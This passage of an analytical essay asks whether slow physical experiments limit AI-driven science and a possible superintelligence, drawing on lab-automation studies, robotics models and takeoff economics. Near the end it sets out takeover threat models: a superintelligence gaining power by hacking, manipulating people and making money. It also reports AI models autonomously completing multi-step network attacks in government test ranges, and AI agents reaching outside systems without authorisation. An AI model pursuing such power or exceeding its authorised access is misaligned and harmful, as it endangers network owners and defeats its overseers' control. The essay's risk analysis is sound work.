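Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that moved the robots, grew the bacteria for the lysate, and loaded and unloaded supplies. They also ran the tests behind the headline figure by hand, in small tubes. The record mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. People therefore still had to check promising mixtures from the plates under better conditions. Another leading mixture, tested on twelve other proteins, produced enough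 of six for a standard test to detect.

Ginkgo's announcement, carried by ManufacturingTomorrow, notes that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the practical details of laboratory work still need experienced operators. Those operators supported the loop but did not choose the 78 mixtures on each plate, so P3 is false for this kind of experiment in a laboratory built to run it.

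### A model with human hands

A few weeks before the Ginkgo results, OpenAI published *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), which describes a test of whether GPT-5 could improve a routine method for copying DNA in harmless bacteria. The start-up Red Queen Bio supplied the laboratory. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations, scientists did all the physical work of testing them and counting the resulting colonies, and the best results went into the next prompt. The rest of the prompt stayed the same throughout, and the scientists gave no advice beyond answering clarifying questions.

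After five rounds and 44 variations, GPT-5 had found a way of joining pieces of DNA that worked 2.6 times as well as the standard method. It used two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had combined for this purpose. The method did worse without one or both of them, so the proteins seem to be responsible for the improvement. In parallel, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways to get the DNA into bacteria, which the team tested in a single round. The best one worked 36 times as well as the usual procedure. Together, the two changes gave a 79-fold improvement.

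Most of the gain therefore came from the part with no iteration. The best change was a simple handling step that specialists tend to avoid because they consider the cells fragile. GPT-5 found it in one round, which fits the earlier point that a good guess and a batch of parallel tests can sometimes replace a long series. This procedure may also have had more room for improvement than the other.

The five rounds also show how noise can skew the results that guide a loop. In the first screening, the scientists tested each variation only once. When they repeated the eight best, many did worse. Because of a lucky result in one round, the next included a whole family of similar methods. More repeats would have prevented some of this but taken more of the scientists' time.

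The team then had a robot carry out one of the improved methods from instructions written in plain English. A language model converted the instructions into robot actions, a camera system located the tubes, and another program planned the arm's path. The improved method beat the standard one by a factor of 2.13 when the robot carried them out and 2.39 when people did, so the robot's results alone could have shown which method was better. But with either method, the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. OpenAI suggests that this may be because the robot handled liquids less precisely, controlled temperature less well and missed some subtleties of how people handle cells.

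### Candidate drugs and designed proteins

Google's Co-Scientist plays a smaller part in the laboratory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents, based on Google's Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. AI judges rated the system's best hypotheses higher the longer it ran, with no sign of levelling off. These ratings show that more compute produced hypotheses that AI judges preferred, but laboratory experiments were needed to test whether the hypotheses were true.

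In one test, the researchers used the system to look for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed 30 of its suggestions and selected five, three of which slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The result was unsurprising for at least one of the three, because doctors had already tried it in leukaemia patients, with limited success. In a harder test, the system had to name drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and it received no expert feedback. Specialists picked the top three, and one of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells.

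That drug, KIRA6, was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against non-cancerous cells. But it was less potent against two of the four leukaemia cell types than against the non-cancerous cells, so it could harm healthy cells before reaching a useful dose. The system had found a drug worth further laboratory study, which is a normal result at this stage of research, but much more work would be needed to produce a treatment.

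People chose the candidates, ran the tests and interpreted the measurements, and no results went back to the system for another round. *Nature* published a paper on a similar system, Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, on the same day. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) reports that Robin can also evaluate data from some kinds of biological experiment. According to Nature Asia, both teams intend a scientist to stay involved throughout.

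Protein design needs even fewer rounds of testing. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude models designed proteins to stick to a chosen target, with little human involvement after the first prompt. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked. If each design has an independent 20% chance of working, a laboratory that tests ten at once has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so it may not need a second round.

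Success rates for individual targets varied widely around the average, from 90% to zero, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports success on 14 of the 15. When every design for a target fails, a larger batch may not help, and the model would have to learn from the failures. A closed loop would be most useful in such cases.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

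On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system, which it named ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic suggested that ART might lead to a new gene-editing tool. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic says this kind of analysis might have taken an experienced scientist weeks or months.

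Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says they found the associated RNA molecules and protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, but had not yet published the findings. They had used Claude regularly for three years. The Insider's Russian account, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, adds that Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

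Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Mestre's work influenced the result. Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it and what that pattern might mean.

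Two groups can easily find the same thing in the same public data, so the overlap is weak evidence of a leak. But outsiders can't check what went into Claude's training, so Anthropic's denial is hard to verify. The dispute affects how much credit Claude deserves for originality, but it has little bearing on P3, because in either case the agents searched a database and people did the laboratory work. The researchers have not yet established what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

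### Who did what

The table applies the same questions to six of these projects.

| Project | Goal | Choice of experiments | Moving material | Measurement | Next round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist (carbon-joining reactions) | People | GPT-4 | Robot; people carried plates | People | None | One |
| A-Lab | People | Software | Robots | X-ray instrument and software | Software | Varied by material |
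| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5 | Robots; people loaded supplies and did final tests | Automatic reader | GPT-5, after improvements by people | Six |
| GPT-5 and Red Queen Bio | People | GPT-5 | People | People | GPT-5 | Five, plus one separate round |
| Co-Scientist (leukaemia drugs) | People | System proposed drugs; specialists chose | People | People | People | Two separate single rounds |
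| Claude and the enzymes | People | Agents chose what to examine in the database | People | People | Agents, within the database search | One search, then laboratory work |

People set the goal in every project. Language models have taken over most in choosing experiments, and in the two GPT-5 projects they also decided what to try next. How much of the material handling is automated depends mainly on the equipment installed, and hardly at all on which model is in charge. The A-Lab's planning software was far less capable than GPT-5 at almost everything else, but it had better equipment for handling material than GPT-5 had at Red Queen Bio.

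Their developers chose to publish these projects, so the table can't show how often such attempts fail. *The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven "AI scientist" systems based on language models. It marks four as running their own experiments, and three of those four work in computer science. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes the evidence for AI-controlled laboratory robots in medicine as still small.

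### When beginners follow the model's advice

Robots might be unnecessary if a model could tell anyone what to do. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much such advice helps by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of two groups. One could use language models, and the other had only the internet. The core laboratory sequence was completed by 5.2% of the language model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not significant.

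Those percentages represent only about four or five people in each group, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although chance could explain that too. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones might give better advice. Still, more than nine in ten of the people who could ask a model questions at any time failed to finish. At Red Queen Bio, trained scientists carried out instructions from a model of about the same period without much trouble. The two studies had very different tasks, but together they suggest that the skill of the person following the advice matters a great deal.

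Claude helped beginners program a robot dog in Project Fetch, an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. Eight Anthropic employees without robotics experience split into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the dog and its sensors, which involves a lot of confusing documentation. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball entirely autonomously.

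Programming a robot is mostly software work, and beginners can paste the error messages into a chat with a language model. But a small mistake still had physical consequences when the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and someone had to grab the dog and switch it off. Each team had only four people, all from the company that makes Claude, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement.

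### How a model moves a robot arm

The laboratory robots at Ginkgo follow fixed programs and depend on every plate being in the right place. A general-purpose robot has to respond to what it sees. In recent years, developers have done this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is a clear example of a single model that produces both words and movements. Its developers took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots, with each movement written as eight whole numbers. One number sets whether the robot stops, three set how far the hand moves in each direction, three set how it rotates, and one sets how far the gripper opens. Most of the numbers run from 0 to 255. If the hand can move up to 5 cm either way in one step, each unit represents about 0.4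 mm. The model outputs the numbers as tokens, the robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the model runs again, up to three times a second.

A model that predicts tokens can control a robot arm directly. In trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier robot model without the same training on web data. This is evidence that ordinary pre-training helps with physical tasks, but the pre-training mainly helped RT-2 recognise what to pick up and where to put it. It did not teach the robot any kind of movement missing from the robot recordings.

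Folding a shirt takes more than three movements a second, so the start-up Physical Intelligence adds a second, smaller network to its model π0. This network starts with random numbers and refines them in several passes into a smooth sequence of up to 50 movements, about one second of motion. Google's Gemini Robotics, from 2025, runs a large model on a remote server and a smaller one on the robot. The smaller model turns the large model's output into movements quickly enough for the robot to react.

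A robot's success rate depends heavily on how much practice it has had with the task. With up to 100 demonstrations of a new short task, Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight tasks. For longer and more delicate jobs, such as packing a lunch box, it averaged 79% after 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that one of its models could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it often made mistakes. A later model practised with reinforcement learning and then made espresso for 13 hours.

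Robot models have done worse in outside tests without extra training. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried a version of π0 in more than 300 trials in their own laboratory. On average, it got about 42% of the way through a task, and it sometimes froze partway or misjudged how high to lift an object. These are 2025 models, and robot models have been improving quickly, but the difference between practised and unpractised tasks matters for research because the next task is often new.

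Demonstrations also take longer to collect than text. If each takes a minute, 5,000 of them take 83 hours. Recording that many for each of 100 laboratory techniques would take one person about four working years. Robots that apply what they learn from one task to others would need fewer demonstrations, which is the main reason for using one general model.

Simulation could provide some of the practice. In *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, Goldman (2026) describes systems that generate simulated environments where a robot can train before acting in the real world. These systems need expensive video data and a lot of computing power. Ming-Yu Liu, a vice-president at the chip company Nvidia, told Goldman that his "holy grail" is to teach robots new skills from a few examples and have them perform consistently. So at least one leading developer still regarded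 this as a goal in May 2026.

Goldman also quotes LeCun, who says that AI systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". That claim is too strong, because RT-2 was built on a language model and performed better as a result. The claim is better supported if LeCun means a model without any robot data, since even RT-2 learned all its movements from recordings of robots.

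### Tacit skill, breakdowns and setting up

Much of what people still do in these laboratories is hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published instructions alone. Everyone who got one to work had been in contact with people from a laboratory that already had one, and such contact was sometimes not enough.

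Tacit skill includes things a technician may be unable to describe, such as how firmly to hold a tube or how quickly to tilt it. A robot model can in principle learn these from demonstrations, without a description. But most recordings consist of video and joint positions, which leave out much of what the technician feels. Tacit skill also includes details that nobody knows are important. Some of the laser builders copied the length of a wire from a working machine before anyone understood why it had to be short. More sensors might record such details, but only if somebody thinks to measure them.

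The robot that grew a tenth as many colonies probably had problems of both kinds. Its instructions were complete enough for a trained person, and it followed them well enough to rank two methods correctly. That may be enough for an experiment that compares two options, but such a low yield would be a serious problem for one that works only if almost every cell survives.

Models are getting better at the part of this knowledge that people can express in words. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a test in which models use unpublished data to predict how changes to real laboratory procedures affected the outcome. GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, scored 63.2%, and the general model GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Such predictions would still often be wrong, so a laboratory would have to run the experiments, but it could start with better ones.

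Breakdowns are harder to automate than routine work because each one may be different. At Ginkgo, one of the chemicals kept forming solid particles in its stock liquid, and staff had to find a version that stayed dissolved. GPT-5's notebook entries reported the resulting variation between copies, but GPT-5 could not inspect the liquid or try another one. A model with cameras and a general-purpose robot might be able to do this, but the fixed machines in that laboratory could not.

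Setting up a new kind of experiment takes the most human work. Ginkgo's robots could test thousands of protein mixtures because people had already chosen the instruments, connected them and written the programs. To make cathode powders, Ginkgo would need furnaces, equipment for handling dusty materials and a way to build and test batteries. GPT-5 could probably write much of the control software, as Claude did for the robot dog, but people would still have to install the furnaces and investigate problems such as powder sticking to its container.

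## How much slow experiments would hold back a very capable AI

Suppose people have installed the furnaces and dealt with the sticky powder, and a very capable AI can have machines or people run any experiment it chooses. A furnace run still takes ten hours. How quickly the AI could develop new technology depends on how much of the work is waiting for experiments rather than thinking.

### A ten-year project

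Imagine that a battery company needs ten years to develop a new cathode. Its staff spend six of those years thinking, which here includes reading, calculating and planning. They spend the other four waiting for 40 experiments, each of which takes about five weeks and depends on the result of the one before.

If a project needs six years of thinking and four years of experiments, an AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in about three weeks. The experiments would still take four years, so the project would take about 4.1 years. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that it needed only 20, half the original number, the project would take about 2.1 years.

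| Speed of thinking | 40 experiments | 20 experiments | 4 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 years | 8 years | 6.4 years |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 years | 2.6 years | 1 year |
| 100 times faster | 4.1 years | 2.1 years | 0.5 years |
| Instant | 4 years | 2 years | 0.4 years |

Most of the benefit of faster thinking comes from the first tenfold speedup. Going from 10 to 100 times human speed saves about half a year, while halving the number of experiments saves two years.

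Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. For a project with both kinds of improvement, it becomes

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − w)/s + w/k]

where w is the share of the original time spent waiting, s is how many times faster the thinking gets, and k is how many times shorter the waiting gets. With w = 0.4, s = 100 and k = 1, the project goes about 2.5 times as fast. With k = 2 it goes nearly five times as fast.

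The formula assumes that thinking and waiting happen one after the other, and that s and k are independent. The second assumption is too pessimistic, because a fast thinker has time to think more. If the AI gave each experiment ten times as much thought as people would, the thinking would take 0.6 years instead of 0.06. The extra thinking would be worthwhile if it removed at least six of the 40 experiments. The formula also assumes that w is known, but some of the apparent waiting may be samples sitting in a queue over the weekend, which a robot could avoid.

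### Which delays can shrink

Parallel tests, better-chosen experiments and simulation can all reduce the waiting, within the limits described earlier. Better instruments can also reduce it by detecting after a day an effect that used to take a month to detect.

Other delays have a minimum length. If a battery has to survive 1,000 cycles of two hours' charging and two hours' discharging, the test lasts about five and a half months. Testing 10,000 batteries at once takes just as long. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat, but they first have to show that heat causes the same damage as years of normal use. Many human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so growing 1,000 from one takes about ten days. A trial to test whether patients live five years longer needs at least five years of follow-up, unless doctors find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

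Money and political decisions can shorten delays from construction, supply chains and permits. But these delays also limit other ways of speeding up research, such as running experiments in parallel. Running 1,000 furnace experiments at once takes 1,000 furnaces, and somebody has to make them, deliver them and get permission to operate them.

### Decades of biology in a few years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes the best-known argument that progress could be very fast despite these delays. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. He therefore already assumes the access to physical experiments that sceptics say a model on its own lacks.

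Amodei asks what else such an AI would need, because extra intelligence could be useless without other inputs, just as extra pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. He thinks these limits will hold the AI back at first, but that it will gradually find ways around many of them, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment.

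For biology, he guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because working in parallel gets more done without shortening any series of steps that must happen in order. If a cathode takes four years to develop, a company with 1,000 laboratories could have 1,000 cathodes after four years but none after the first year.

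By Amdahl's law, even an AI that thought instantly could make a project ten times faster only if the remaining waiting took no more than 10% of the original time. Waiting takes up 40% of the cathode project, so the AI would have to eliminate three quarters of that waiting.

Amodei thinks biology allows this because much of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and most of these don't depend on one another. The same few researchers often make several, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many also could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

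This evidence is suggestive but biased. In hindsight, CRISPR was clearly the clue worth following, but nobody counts the hundreds of similar clues that led nowhere. An AI would still have to test many such clues, though it could do so in parallel. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have better equipment and more assistants than their rivals.

Amodei is more persuasive about clinical trials. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months might have been enough. But a smaller trial isn't necessarily shorter. He accepts that because ageing takes decades, testing treatments for it would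 require reliable early signs of success.

### Speed limits after the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect much slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI affects the world only when people turn new methods into products and adopt them throughout the economy, and that there are "speed limits at each stage". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes them as expecting the large effects to take decades.

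In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI with electricity, which factories had to reorganise to use. He also cites estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures seem to predate the agents of 2026, but they are evidence that many people can try a technology without relying on it much.

Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Amodei mostly counts discoveries, while Narayanan and Kapoor count changes in how people live and work. If an AI found a better cathode in two years and carmakers took another ten to build the factories, both sides could say they were right. Amodei also chose a field that favors his view, because medicine, as he notes, is unusually good at getting its inventions used.

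They do disagree about invention itself, because Narayanan thinks adoption limits innovation too. He says in his slides that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. Fatal crashes happen about once in 100 million miles of driving in the United States, so a developer has to log hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars cause fewer. A larger fleet would cover those miles sooner, but a city may not allow one until a small fleet has proved safe, and thinking faster does little to shorten that process.

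The comparison with electricity is weaker than the one with cars, because AI might help a factory owner work out a new floor plan, which electricity couldn't do. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that their thesis holds even if AI systems improve themselves, because many of the limits on AI's power are outside the systems. That is convincing for permits, customers and factories, but less so for AI research, where developers can start using a new model the day it is ready.

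### Does AI research escape the limit?

An AI that studies AI can run its experiments on computers, without physical lab equipment, and a company can add artificial researchers far more quickly than human ones. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of a model within hours by taking chips away from other work.

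Copies of an AI would still have to wait for experiments. A training run can last for weeks, and copies that share the same chips can't all run large experiments at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If AI systems took over all the thinking, compute for experiments could become the bottleneck.

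Cunningham and eight other economists ask when better AI would speed up AI research so much that progress kept accelerating without more staff or more chips. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms, but each further improvement also tends to be harder to find. In their simplified test, the acceleration sustains itself if

r × u × c > 1

Here r is how strongly extra research effort improves algorithms, and it equals 1 if doubling the effort eventually doubles their efficiency. The second factor, u, is how much one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research productivity, and c is how strongly better algorithms raise the index. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.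 So u has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate that it is 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

The product is therefore about 0.6. A one-off 10% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further 6% or so, then about 3%, and the total would level off at roughly 25%. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and different inputs could easily change its conclusion. One estimate they list, which includes every stage of development, puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and u would have to be only 7%, which is less than their estimate of its present value. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six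 months, and counting that growth would lower r again. The numbers are consistent with the loop still being too weak, but they don't establish it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger.

They describe another way an acceleration could stall. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step no longer needs any compute, training still needs half as much as before. Amdahl's law applies here too, so progress would come in a burst and then slow down. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Interconnects expects many kinds of friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

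### The reply from those who expect a fast takeoff

People who expect a rapid acceleration can accept all this and reply that it doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It assumes no added computing power and a feedback strength of 0.7, below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself. The result is still 3.5 years of progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. That is about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

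A weak loop can give this result because full automation is a huge, sudden increase in research effort. The loop then adds to that increase for a while, even though each round adds less than the last. This argument is the strongest reply to Cunningham and colleagues, since it makes their threshold much less important. But it assumes full automation. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at tenfold. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says AI already speeds up its development work but cannot yet design and build its own successor.

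*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) warns against inferring the answer from current trends. In its model, progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and such a loop can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15% threshold discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

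### Getting better at the wrong thing

Even a rapid acceleration might produce a system that is superhuman at AI research and little else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research would produce such a system if it stayed inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

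His argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody becomes good at most tasks without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because the AI can't check success at a task it doesn't yet understand, and because some of the information comes into existence only when real people make choices.
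5. The information therefore has to come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow.

Programming is the main exception, because the internet contains the code programmers write, while for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning a job from those to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test. If automatic grading is that unreliable for code, an isolated AI would have even more trouble telling whether its successor had become better at something like winning an election.

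Reed is most convincing about tasks that depend on other people's choices. A company can't use a simulation to find out what customers will pay for a product nobody has seen, because the customers don't know yet. A cathode's voltage, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a laboratory can measure it without selling any batteries. In physical science, the missing signal comes from experiments, so the AI could get it without first spreading through the economy.

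Reed considers the reply that an AI could develop an excellent learning method in the data centre and pick up everything else quickly after leaving it. He doubts that it could tell which method was best without trying them on a varied set of real problems. But companies already have many real problems whose answers they could withhold from the AI, including old experiments, court cases and engineering failures. Recent models also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, which suggests that practice in one setting can help in another, though those games are much simpler than an election. Reed may be right that such practice would not be enough, but he presents his view as partly speculative and has no experiment that tests it.

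Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same outcome in their model, which separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. They show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. They also say that this division is too sharp, because progress in tasks that are easy to check may eventually lead to progress in others.

### Frictions on the way to superintelligence

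Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence, and suggest what might counter each one:

| Possible obstacle | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations, practice and data that models generate |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Income from AI, greater efficiency and more construction |
| Neural networks of the present kind are not enough | Further research, perhaps with help from AI |
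| Research gets harder | AI researchers that choose better experiments and cost less to run |
| Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, or learning directly from interaction |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability quickly and reliably | Tests that AI helps to create and grade |
| Governments or companies deliberately slow development | Economic and military competition |

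Reed's worry about measures is close to the sixth obstacle, and Genewein and colleagues consider it a serious possibility.

Physical experiments matter most to the fifth. Genewein and colleagues ask whether a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could arrive at general relativity, and think it highly improbable. If a superintelligence has to form new concepts from raw observations, it also has to test them against reality. They call this the "Embodied Bottleneck", and say it could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of empirical science. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects move slowly, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely for long.

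This would be a severe limit, but it assumes that current models can't form new concepts and that a superintelligence would have to. Both claims are uncertain. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much any of the seven obstacles matters. Their report leaves out robotics forecasts, so it doesn't estimate how quickly robots might relieve the bottleneck.

### Impossible, slower or limited at first

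People can draw three different conclusions from the need for physical work, and the arguments for one often get used to support another.

Slow experiments don't support the boldest claim, that physical work makes superintelligence impossible, because a finite delay, however long, doesn't make something impossible. Reed says he doesn't consider superintelligence impossible. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says they regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but that is an objection to the concept and doesn't concern how long experiments take.

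A more modest conclusion is that physical work delays superintelligence. This is likely if reaching it requires many more chips, because somebody has to build the factories and power stations. It is also likely if Reed is right about practice or if the Embodied Bottleneck is real. If better algorithms on existing chips are enough, physical work might hardly delay it.

Superintelligence might also arrive just as soon but be able to do less at first. Such a system might surpass every mathematician and programmer within months and still have no new cathode, because the 1,000-cycle test takes more than five months however clever the designer is. It would become more capable in the physical world as results came in and people or robots built more laboratories. This is close to Amodei's view.

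Whether that system counts as a superintelligence depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to do ten years of a research field's work in about one. If a cathode needed four years of unavoidable waiting, the system could not meet that standard in cathode research, however intelligent it was, though it might easily do so in mathematics.

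## Which goals and which catastrophes need physical trial and error

A system that outdid every mathematician and programmer might still be dangerous while it waited months for a battery test. People often use the input-output argument to suggest otherwise, reasoning that if a language model can only suggest steps, it can do no harm until somebody decides to carry them out. How reassuring this is depends on which dangers need new physical experiments and who could run them.

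### What the argument would establish

If the argument is sound with the revised P2, a model with nothing attached to it can't develop a physical technology that needs new measurements. This would rule out one kind of catastrophe, in which a model invents and builds a new weapon or machine without help from people, laboratories or robots.

The argument doesn't cover harm that needs no new measurements, such as breaking into a computer network, defrauding people or making a weapon that somebody has already developed. Even for new technology, the protection ends when somebody connects the model to a laboratory, as OpenAI and Ginkgo did. The argument also doesn't address what a system with a laboratory would try to do, because it is about what a model can do.

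Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence gaining power. It could research better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate people and quickly make a lot of money, all without a laboratory.

Goals differ in how much physical work they need and who might notice it:

| Goal | Example of harm | Is new physical trial and error necessary? | Who could supply it | Who might notice |
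|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital action only | Sabotage through a computer network | No | Nobody needs to | Network defenders, the model's developer |
| Influence over people | Fraud, propaganda | No | Nobody needs to | The people it talks to, online platforms, banks |
| Known physical processes | A weapon of a known type | Usually only practice | The user, or hired or deceived helpers | Helpers, suppliers, the model's developer |
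| New physical technology | A weapon of a new type | Usually | Laboratory staff, robots | Laboratory staff, suppliers, regulators |
| Industry without human help | AI that could survive human extinction | Yes, continually | Robots, and people until robots replace them | Almost anyone, though it may look like ordinary automation |

### Action inside computers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

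AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, which centres on the computers that control industrial equipment. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since come close to completing the 32-step attack. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about seven months behind.

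These simulations are easier than most real attacks. AISI gave the models network access at the start, nobody defended the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself on a small, poorly defended network. The security company Irregular tested a newer model against a range of targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it failed against fully hardened ones. During tests in 2026, AI agents also reached real outside systems without authorisation.

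Trial and error is cheap in this setting. The Decoder puts the cost of a full-length test with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, three attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. A real attacker might not get three attempts, because a defender who notices the first can close the gap. The model's developer may also spot the attack in its records, but only if the attacker uses the developer's own service rather than an open model on somebody else's computer.

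### Influence over people

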